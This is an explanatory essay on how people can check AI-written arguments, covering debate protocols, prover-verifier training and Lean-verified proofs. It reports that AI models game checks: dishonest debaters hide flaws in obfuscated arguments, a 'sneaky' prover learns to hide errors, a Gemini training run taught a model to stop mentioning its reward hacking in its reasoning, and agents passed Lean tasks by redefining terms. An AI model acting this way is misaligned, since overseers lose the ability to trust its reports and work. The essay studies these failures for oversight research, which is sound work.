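1. p² − 1 is a multiple of 8.
   - p is odd, so p − 1 and p + 1 are neighbouring even numbers.
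   - One of them is a multiple of 4, so their product, p² − 1, is a multiple of 8.
2. p² − 1 is a multiple of 3.
   - One of p − 1, p and p + 1 is a multiple of 3.
   - It isn't p, because p is a prime greater than 3, so it must be one of the others.
3. p² − 1 is a multiple of 24, by 1 and 2, because 8 and 3 have no common factor.

Someone who reads only the numbered lines has three statements to think about. They can see how the proof works before deciding which details to check, and two people could check the details of lines 1 and 2 separately.

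Leron mainly wanted to help students understand proofs, while the computer scientist Leslie Lamport wanted to prevent mistakes. Lamport's *How to Write a Proof* (1995) recommends numbering every step and naming the earlier steps that justify it. Each level in his system ends with a step that explains why the steps above it prove the goal. If an author falsely claimed that lines 1 and 2 show p to be prime, the reader would see that inference at the top level as a step to check. Judges in the film-review experiment also had to check this kind of step, but without access to the source.

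Lamport's best example is a short proof of the Schröder–Bernstein theorem in a well-known topology textbook. He found a mistake in it while expanding it for students. Years later he reread the proof and could see nothing wrong, but he found the mistake again within minutes of starting to rewrite it in levels. In 2012 he recommended putting proofs written in levels on a screen, where readers can hide or open the lower levels.

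The anecdote shows that writing a proof in levels can expose an error to its author, but it is weaker evidence that the layout helps a reader. In a 2011 paper, Evan Fuller, Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and colleagues compared students who read proofs in Leron's format with students who read ordinary versions. The format helped students recognise a good summary but did not generally improve their answers to other questions about the proof. The questions tested understanding, so the results don't show whether the format would help readers find more errors.

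Writing proofs this way takes a lot of work, which is one reason few mathematicians do it. A language model could save them that work, but it would then choose how to split the argument. The top level might describe a cleaner argument than the details support, and a reader who read only that level would not notice.

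## Debate and training for readable arguments

A reader who reads only the top level of a proof may miss a mistake further down, but a second model could look for it and point it out. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models to do this. Two models answer the same question and take turns making short statements. A person then judges which gave the most useful true information, and training rewards the winner.

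Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One model suggests Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge prefers it until the first model objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second model replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of objections and replies, rather than covering everything about the two places, until a model has nothing left that could change the judge's mind.

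Debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. If they are, a model that faces a capable opponent does best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues say that experiments are needed to determine whether this holds in any particular setting.

### Following one path

They also describe a debate about counting prime numbers, which shows how much reading the method can save. Suppose one model, the proposer, claims that there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18. The other model, the critic, correctly objects that the count is too high, but the judge doesn't want to test every number. The proposer therefore has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, and the critic picks a half where the count is wrong. The models repeat this with the chosen half until one number is left for the judge to test.

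| Range | Proposer's count | Proposer's counts for the two halves | Half the critic disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 48–55 |
| 48–55 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 48–51 |
| 48–51 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 48–49 |
| 48–49 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 49 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the count for the whole range, and then that 49 is 7 × 7 and so not prime. That takes six additions and one test, and the judge never considers more than three counts at a time. The proposer can't hide the error by moving it to another count, because if a total is wrong, at least one of its halves is wrong too. If all the proposer's counts had been right, the critic would have had nothing to dispute.

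Doubling the range adds only one round. The earlier tree with 1,048,576 premises would need 20 rounds, so at a minute per check the judge would finish in about 21 minutes instead of almost nine years.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the judge's reading in bits. In one version of debate, the proposer writes out the result of every step in a calculation and the critic names one step as wrong. If there are s steps, each with two inputs and a yes-or-no result, the judge reads at most

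log₂ s + 3

bits. The first term covers the critic's choice of step, and the other three bits are the step's result and its two inputs. For a million steps, that makes about 23 bits. A person would have to read more, because a step in an ordinary argument is at least a sentence long.

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe which questions debate could settle in principle. They assume the judge's work can grow only as a fixed power of the question's length. If a single model presents an answer, the judge can handle problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as sudoku. With a debate, the judge can handle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with similarly limited memory, even if the calculation takes an astronomically long time.

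This result assumes that both models play perfectly, however much computing that takes, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and don't expect real models to reach that limit. In their own experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Flaws that neither model can find

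The debate about primes worked because the critic could tell which half was wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics problems in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them.

One trick was to make claims that were all true but together suggested something false, which left the honest debater with no false claim to dispute. Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round about which answer the claims really supported, which in effect let the honest debater demand a global check. Another trick was to say something vague and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. When the debaters are models, a developer can save a copy of one when it makes a statement, and the opponent can then ask the copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know which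 part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't tell which meaning would help its side.

Researchers studying debate found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can locate. One example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test proves that it has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater could still argue that it has none, by claiming that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false. But the honest debater would have to learn something about the factors to say which one, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Dividing the ranges further doesn't help.

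Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably spot the flaw in this example, because an honest debater could explain that testing for factors is much easier than finding them. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. To build one, a dishonest debater picks a claim that sounds relevant and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. If the claim is false, assuming it makes the wrong answer easier to defend. After the debater has done this many times, the argument probably contains several false claims, and even the dishonest debater doesn't know which ones are false.

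Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. A judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Otherwise, the judge sees 20 sound steps, a critic who says there is a mistake somewhere and another debater who says there isn't. The judge would see the same thing if the argument were sound and the critic were lying, so always siding with the critic would mean rejecting sound arguments too.

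Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument from a debate only if it is small enough for someone to find a flaw by searching, or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws. They believed many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. For example, an expert's long experience may justify 90% confidence, but the expert may not be able to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

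### Writing everything out

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid hidden flaws by having the proposer write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. The critic reads all of it and points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. An honest model can win with a realistic amount of computing power, even against a dishonest model whose computing power is unlimited.

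The method works only if a readable argument exists and the model can write it, so it doesn't help with knowledge that a model can't spell out, like that of Barnes and Christiano's expert. It saves the judge, but not the models, a great deal of reading.

People also disagree about individual steps. In one example, a model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because of its methods. The model must predict what proportion of people would agree that the study is flawed. If it predicts three-quarters and the critic objects, human raters vote, and the model wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

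Small errors in such predictions could add up over a long argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume a limit, K, on how sensitive the conclusion is to them. If each judgement's probability changes by at most one percentage point, the conclusion's probability changes by less than K points. The number of human judgements then grows with K² but doesn't depend on the length of the argument. In the worst case, K is as large as the number of steps, and the method doesn't reduce the number of human judgements needed.

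Although the number of judgements doesn't grow, the constants in the published protocol put it at about 20 million for the disputed step, even when K = 1. The proof is about how the number grows, so a practical version might need far fewer. The proof also doesn't address what happens when people are consistently wrong about some kinds of question.

### Putting odds on each claim

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) require the argument to be robust. The proposer splits the question into subclaims without writing out all the details. The critic estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The proposer then picks a subclaim and says whether the critic's estimate is too high or too low, and the two models split that subclaim in the same way. At the end, a person judges one small claim.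 If the proposer named the right direction, it gets a larger reward the further off the critic's estimate was.

Suppose the proposer offers ten subclaims, and both models know that one is false but not which. The critic can give each a 90% chance of being true. The proposer will most likely pick a true one, in which case the critic's estimate is only 10 points too low. If the proposer hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. So the proposer gains little from a flaw it can't locate.

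The drawback is that a critic can also give low odds to the subclaims of a sound argument. To be sure of winning, an honest proposer has to know whether each subclaim is true and split the question so that the conclusion is stable. A conclusion is stable if small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion.

For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each study has a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the majority changes is at most 4ε, however many studies there are. An argument with ten subclaims that must all be true is less stable, because the probability that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10ε.

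If we call this multiplier ρ, an honest proposer's guaranteed average reward after splitting the question d times is

1/ρ^(d+1)

With three splits, the figure is 1/256 for the drug studies and 1/10,000 for the other argument. This kind of debate therefore works poorly for a proof in which every step is essential and much better for a conclusion that rests on many overlapping pieces of evidence.

The method may reject a correct argument if it isn't stable, but an honest critic can still defeat false arguments on average. The critic's work stays in proportion to the proposer's only when each split has few parts, because the bound includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected it. They have not yet tried the method on human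 judges.

### Debates in front of people

Researchers have tested simpler debates on people, and *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) summarises the early results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates between people did not improve the accuracy of judges with limited time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues found that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between models trained only to be persuasive helped both people and weaker models answer questions.

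In most of these experiments, debaters argued over questions about a story that they could read and the judges could not, using verified quotations as evidence. Judges may find it harder to decide who is right when they have the same information as the debaters but reason less well, because a quotation often can't settle that kind of dispute.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric could sway judges. Language models debated detective stories with known solutions, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each of 369 human judges read one debate, but not the story, and picked a suspect. In most debates, Liu and colleagues had a model rewrite one side's arguments to exploit a bias. Some rewrites relied heavily on information the judge had seen early on, while others contained fallacies, added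 jargon or were longer.

The rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. The estimates for the four tactics were all between 7 and 11 points, but there were too few judges to confirm an effect for any one tactic.

This is good evidence that presentation can sway judges, but it probably overstates the problem for debate. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. The longer versions also contained an extra supporting reason, so people may have had some reason to prefer them. More importantly, the other side's speeches stayed the same, so the opponent couldn't expose a new fallacy or explain the jargon, which is how debate is supposed to protect judges. The participants also had to weigh a whole exchange, and rhetoric should matter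 less when the judge only has to check a single claim, such as whether 49 is prime.

### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

Developers can also train a model to write arguments that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues first showed what happens without such training. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, were slower and less accurate than they had been with solutions from before this training.

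Kirchner and colleagues then used a much smaller model as a stand-in for the human reader. Each round of their method, prover-verifier training, has two stages:

1. They train the small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They train the large model, the prover, in two roles. In the helpful role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that do.

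The next round starts again with the original models, but the new verifier also trains on the solutions that earlier provers wrote, including the incorrect ones that earlier verifiers accepted.

The rewards have to depend on both correctness and convincing the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues also trained some models only to convince a verifier about a thousandth of their size. Against verifiers from the early rounds, these models learned to score well while getting fewer than 20% of the problems right.

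Over successive rounds, the helpful solutions were correct more often, and contractors judged them faster and more accurately. By the end, they were as easy to judge as the solutions the model wrote before training, when it mostly imitated human-written mathematics. Far more of them were also correct. But the model solved fewer problems than the one rewarded only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

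Contractors became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, though this was a pilot study with design flaws. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might have a single subtle error, such as an equation that didn't match the wording of the problem. The method therefore also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes, which could be useful for training checkers.

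The method worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. When the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When it was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a tiny verifier can't check the work at all, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size. They say that poorly chosen training settings might also explain these failures.

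The method needs problems with known answers. The contractors judged only short solutions to school problems, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would make a trace of several thousand steps easier to check.

### When training makes the text less informative

Rewarding or penalising what a model writes can also teach it to leave things out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

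Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common, while words associated with it became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

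In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. Google describes the run as small and "not part of any production model", so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. An earlier OpenAI paper, which *The Most Forbidden Technique* summarises, similarly found that models under enough pressure learned to keep their intentions out of their reasoning while still exploiting flaws in their tasks.

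Prover-verifier training also changes what a model writes, and Kirchner and colleagues applied it to the reasoning itself. They suggest separating a model's reasoning from its proof that the answer is correct, so that developers could leave the reasoning trace alone and train the model to write a second, clearer argument for the reader. That argument would be enough for someone checking a theorem, but not for a loan applicant who asks whether the model used their postcode.

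## Machine-checked proofs and what people still read

A model can write a proof in the formal language of a proof assistant instead of in English, and the proof assistant then checks every inference. The best-known AI-written formal proofs of 2026 are in Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began in 2013. People have much less to read when a proof is in Lean, but they still have to confirm exactly what it proves.

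### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, every object has a type, roughly as a spreadsheet treats 7 as a number and "seven" as text. The type of a proof is the statement it proves. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. To use this function to prove B, an author has to supply a proof of A, and Lean checks that its type is A.

Step 8 of the argument about primes combines statement 3 (p is not a multiple of 3) with statement 7 (one of p − 1, p and p + 1 is a multiple of 3). In Lean, the author would apply a short function to the proofs of those two statements. If the author supplied the proof of statement 2 (p is odd) instead of statement 3 by mistake, Lean would report an error, because the two statements are different types.

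A program inside Lean called the kernel makes these checks. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) explain in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that the kernel's developers keep it small so that people can audit it. The language models and search programs that write proofs can be large and unreliable, because the kernel checks the finished proof wherever it came from. Lean can also list the axioms, or unproved assumptions, behind a proof. This list shows any use of "sorry", a placeholder that tells Lean to accept a statement without proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention an audit that rejected 19 of 44 proofs for relying on such a placeholder.

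The kernel performs every local check and much of the global one. If an author presented the ten steps as proof that p is prime whenever p² − 1 is a multiple of 24, the kernel would return an error because the type of the last step would not match the theorem. But the kernel compares the proof only with the formal statement. A person still has to do the statement audit, judging whether that statement and its definitions capture the meaning of the informal claim.

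Writing a proof in Lean also exposes missing premises. Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, believed he had proved that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A journal's reviewer doubted the proof and suggested formalising it. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026) describes how this forced him to write down a claim that his sixty pages had left unstated. He had shown that certain polynomials are not squares of other polynomials, and had assumed that their values were therefore never square numbers. But t² + 1, for example, is not the square of a polynomial, and at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number.

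People still have to trust the software. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. With it, a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem could be displayed with the ticks that normally indicate success. The usual protection is to run a proof through several independently written kernels, since a false proof would then have to get past all of them.

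### What a statement audit has to catch

Suppose a model formalises the claim about primes but adds the condition that p is even. No prime greater than 3 is even, so the theorem applies to no numbers, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a real case from kinetic theory, the study of gases as moving particles. Lean accepted a theorem that referred to a class of functions which, as defined, contained only the zero function. A human reviewer noticed the problem.

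*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) lists six kinds of mismatch. One comes from the order of words such as "every" and "some". Thomas Hales led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. According to a 2017 paper by N. Scharf, Hales had shown that every packing has some constant c, possibly different for each packing, such that its density inside a ball of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r. The intended theorem says that some single c works for every packing.

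Definitions also cause trouble. An author can use those in Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics, which many people have examined and built on. If the author writes a new definition instead, the auditor also has to compare it with the standard meaning.

Kallel and El Louadi, adapting an argument from the philosopher James Fetzer, argue that no tool can fully check whether a formal statement S matches an informal question. For a machine to check this, someone must first express the question formally, as S′, and a person must then judge whether S′ matches the question. The argument shows that human judgement is needed at some point, but people can often choose where to apply it, and some formal statements are much easier to judge than others.

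*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that goes through a paper item by item and looks for matching Lean code. It separates results that nobody has formalised, results with a formal statement but no complete proof, and results whose formal version matches only in part. A reader can then start with the partial matches.

### A counterexample that people digested

OpenAI's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture reached mathematicians in May 2026 as an ordinary written proof. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory, to check it, and he was soon convinced. He and eight others then wrote a shorter version.

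The model's construction used many prime numbers, and it had to balance how many it used against another quantity that needed to stay small. Alon and colleagues explain that Will Sawin, one of the nine, saw that a single prime was enough. Their worked example uses 101. They calculated that this version produces sets of n points with at least about n^(1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸) pairs at distance one. The exponent is only slightly above 1, but any fixed amount above 1 refutes the conjecture.

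Another of the nine, Victor Wang, thought the checking had gone smoothly because the whole argument fits in a few pages for a reader who has taken a graduate course in the subject. Wang added that people might have been less willing to go through the details if it had been a bit longer. So length matters when people read the proof itself.

When mathematicians read a proof, they also check the statement, because nobody can follow the argument without understanding the objects in it. Kallel and El Louadi point out that mathematicians lose this check when a computer verifies the proof for them.

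### Ten results and 218 definitions

On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and computer science, all with Lean proofs. The release contained no placeholders and used only Lean's three standard axioms. OpenAI put the statements in separate files so that auditors could find them easily. Kallel and El Louadi measured the release's contents.

| Part of the release | Amount |
|---|---|
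| Proofs | 20.6 MB |
| Statements | 55.6 KB, in 12 files |
| Theorems in the statement files | 38 |
| Definitions written for the release | 218 |
| Statement of the Connes result alone | 223 lines, with 22 definitions |

The release contained 379 bytes of proof for every byte of statement, so an auditor could ignore more than 99% of it. The 218 definitions made the rest hard to read. For a result about the closest vector problem, which matters in cryptography, the release defines its own Turing machines and its own version of NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. OpenAI's records list the release as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that no human specialist had audited the statements.

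One of the ten results is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture states that two groups of a certain kind must be the same if the algebras built from them match. One of several conditions on the groups is that for every element g except the identity, hgh⁻¹ takes infinitely many values as h varies.

Within a day, a critique claimed that OpenAI's groups fail this condition. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it, and commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. The institution named on the critique seemed to exist only as a website, and the text looked machine-written. Some people settled the question for themselves by asking language models. Four weeks later, Kallel and El Louadi found no specialist who had read the 223 lines and publicly given a verdict.

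Their own account suggests that this objection was easier to answer than they allow. The critics doubted whether lemmas about one class of groups applied to the groups in the construction, but the kernel checks that. They report that the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If the definition is standard, the groups meet the condition, and an auditor could confirm this by reading a few lines. A mistake in the release's definition of the algebra would be more serious, because the kernel can't detect it.

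No published verdict seems to have settled the dispute. In November, Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) listed the result as a disproof of the conjecture. The only complaint it mentions about the August release is that key ideas may have come from other researchers' unpublished work.

Kallel and El Louadi conclude more broadly that the bottleneck is expert reading of statements, however long the proofs are, because certified results can be produced faster than specialists can audit them. If each result costs g to produce, a budget of B buys B/g results. If each audit takes a hours and the specialists in a field can spare H hours, they can audit H/a results. OpenAI reported a cost of under $2,000 per problem, so a million dollars would buy at least 500 results. Specialists with 200 hours to spare each year, at 40 hours per audit, could audit five. The 200 and 40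 hours are invented, but the gap would be large for any plausible choice.

### Testing the argument on the Riemann hypothesis

The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good test because it was very long, but the statement it proved was already in Mathlib. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean, which he had written with Claude. Fukui reports that Alpöge published no paper because he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument and didn't want to post an enormous unreadable document.

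Dozens of people rebuilt the proof on their own computers. Andrew Sutherland, who edits a number theory journal, compiled all 175,187 files, listed the axioms and checked the result with a separately written kernel. The next day, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the Mathlib library, and the organisation that develops Lean jointly certified the statement and the proof. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem was Mathlib's own version of the hypothesis. Several kernels had accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

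OpenAI's whole August release has about 640,000 lines, if they are about as long as those in its Connes statement. Alpöge's proof is roughly 27 times longer, yet people certified it in a day. This supports Kallel and El Louadi's claim that the length of a formal proof is not the bottleneck.

Experts had also read this statement, but years earlier. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), and Fukui recounts a problem with an early version. The zeta function has no finite value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the Lean version had a value at 1 that nobody had chosen. If that value had been zero, the number 1 would have counted as a zero off the line, and the hypothesis would have been false for a reason of no mathematical interest. Loeffler and Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98,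 and the current statement excludes 1 anyway.

Sutherland also used formal proofs that the hypothesis is equivalent to certain inequalities in ordinary arithmetic. One of them, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, is that for every whole number n ≥ 1, the sum of the divisors of n is at most

Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) × ln(Hₙ)

where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the formula gives about 28.3. Someone who doubts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can audit this inequality instead. A person still has to make the last judgement, but it is now about divisors and logarithms.

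The November case therefore weakens one part of Kallel and El Louadi's argument, the assumption that nothing reduces the work an audit takes. Once experts have vetted a definition, everyone who proves a theorem with it can reuse the experts' work. Kallel and El Louadi themselves recommend using library definitions wherever they exist. New areas of mathematics will still need new definitions, and experts will have to read them.

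The comparison is limited because few theorems would persuade dozens of people to lend their computers overnight. Fame alone may not be enough, though. In September, OpenAI released a Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, another famous subject, and Liu reports a dispute over whether its formal statement matched the informal one.

Once the proof was certified, people began to shorten it. By 25 November, a rewrite had cut it to 112,827 lines, about 1/154 of its original length. At ten seconds a line, a full-time reader would need about 24 years to read the original and about eight weeks to read the rewrite. According to the rewrite's description, no mathematician had read it all the way through.

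### Fermat's Last Theorem as a graph

In August, Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians already accepted the theorem, and Andrew Wiles had published the first correct proof in 1995. Dozens of Claude agents turned a version of his proof into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

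Anthropic reports that earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University, describes as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. The work went roughly as follows:

1. An agent added a statement to the graph as a node, with a description in plain language.
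2. Other agents usually checked that the statement was true as written, which caught several false ones early.
3. An agent proved the statement, using other nodes as premises, and Lean checked the proof.
4. Agents consulted the graph to decide what to prove next.

Prove2Me keeps statements and proofs in separate files, so an agent that needs a theorem can read its statement without reading the proof. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems, averaging about 440 lines each. The agents wrote about six billion tokens, far more than one context window holds.

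The graph also helped agents find hidden premises. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a lemma that one agent had marked as a few days' work. Another agent noticed that the lemma's proof depended on a theorem by Kenneth Ribet that the project expected to take months. The second agent then found a shortcut that worked for the one curve needed in the overall proof, but not for the lemma as stated.

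People wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, and software confirmed that it matched Mathlib's version. That line uses nothing more complicated than whole numbers and powers. The agents also wrote thousands of definitions and intermediate statements, but nobody has to check these to trust the result. If an agent had defined an intermediate object wrongly, the definition might be useless for other work, but the theorem would still follow. In the Connes result, the final statement depends on 22 new definitions, so an error in one of them could change what the theorem means.

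Kevin Buzzard, who leads a five-year project to formalise the same theorem, looked for signs of cheating. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he had an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. It found about 100 such lines among the 13 million. He read them himself, and they were harmless.

Buzzard thinks the proof adds nothing to mathematics, since it follows the early literature and hardly anyone doubted Wiles. He was much more impressed that agents could formalise thousands of pages in 11 days. Mathlib can't simply add the code, because its volunteers want people to review proposed changes, and more than 600 are already waiting.

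### Shortcuts through a definition

Agents that write the definitions in their own target statement can easily cheat. An agent asked to prove that a set is infinite could define "infinite" as "not empty" and prove that instead. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a 2026 research swarm, studied by Davide Paglieri and colleagues, that passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks through a shortcut in a definition. Lean's kernel accepted all of those proofs.

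Checking the list of axioms doesn't catch this kind of shortcut, because the agent has changed what the theorem means without adding an improper assumption. Someone has to read the definitions, as with the 218 in OpenAI's August release, or settle the theorem's statement before the agents begin, as Anthropic did for Fermat.

Fixing the statement in advance is the better protection when possible, because whoever does it isn't under pressure to approve a finished result. It doesn't work for open-ended research, where agents choose their own theorems. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest that agents could do some of the auditing there, with people rechecking a random sample to estimate how often the agents are wrong.

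### Verified but not understood

Three months before the Riemann proof, the mathematician Terence Tao warned about proofs of this kind. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and eventually making it part of the field's standard theory. AI speeds up the first two stages most, so Tao expects verified proofs to pile up faster than people can absorb them.

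Tao's rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He regards a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. By that standard, the Riemann proof was incomplete in November. The first long guide for human readers ran to 265 pages and reduced the central inequality to thirteen assumptions that it did not prove. Three mathematicians have since proposed an open collaboration whose goals include a readable proof.

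"Incomplete" is a judgement about what mathematics is for. It gives no reason to doubt the hypothesis, and someone who only needs the theorem can use it today. But a mathematician who wants to apply the same method elsewhere has to know why it works. Even in the Fermat project, a human reviewer pointed out that the proof didn't follow the Barry Mazur argument that people usually cite. Claude reread the finished statements and agreed that the proof had followed an earlier one.

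Tao also points out that human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. Someone checking the proof by hand can use these signs to decide where to slow down. A model may write up the routine and difficult steps equally smoothly, so the reader can't tell which deserve the most attention.

### Checking proofs in ordinary language

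Most AI-written proofs are still in English, at least at first, and other models often check them. OSVerify, which Liu helped to develop, divides the checking between two agents. A proposer breaks the proof into smaller and smaller pieces and suggests possible errors. A validator then classifies these one at a time as not real, minor or substantial.

The developers deliberately tested it with weak models on three sets of solutions. The table shows the percentage of invalid solutions each method rejected when allowed to reject at most 5% of valid ones. A single model scored zero on two sets because it could stay within that limit only by accepting every solution.

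| Method | Putnam competition | Hard2Verify | First Proof (research problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model as judge | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote over 16 judgements | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The First Proof set has only 35 valid solutions, so a method that wrongly rejects two of them exceeds the limit, and one changed verdict could change these figures a good deal. Still, OSVerify beat the vote on all three sets, and Liu reports that it still did when both used the same number of tokens.

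OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints that OpenAI had already reviewed internally. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived revision. Liu and two colleagues had an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks by models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra found no errors in an early draft. OSVerify, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error that affected three places.

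That result suggests that the division of labour matters as well as the strength of the model. But Liu chose these examples and doesn't say how many false alarms they included or how many errors OSVerify missed. In the tests, even the trained version accepted more than a third of the invalid research solutions. A clean report from OSVerify is therefore useful evidence, but far weaker than acceptance by a kernel. OSVerify can, however, check an ordinary paper without anyone having to formalise it first.

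### Where there is no formal statement

Lean can only check formally stated reasoning, and most reasoning is informal. A doctor's diagnosis depends on measurements and on how the body works, and a recommendation to hire a supplier depends on what counts as good service. A model could write a formal argument for either, but the premises would still be claims about the world that no proof checker can test.

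Verified software is the closest use of machine-checked proofs outside mathematics. Programmers write a specification, which states formally what a program must do, and then prove that the program meets it. Some already do this in Lean, with tools such as Velvet, a program verifier released in October 2025 according to a timeline by Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. The specification takes the place of the theorem, and people have to audit it in the same way. For example, a specification for a sorting program might require that the output be in order but not that it contain the same items as the input, in which case a program that always returned an empty list would meet it.

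Kallel and El Louadi argue that the shortage of expert readers will spread to software and cryptography. A proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification captures the security its users need. They recommend assigning named people to review specifications and setting aside time for the work, because otherwise nobody may do it.

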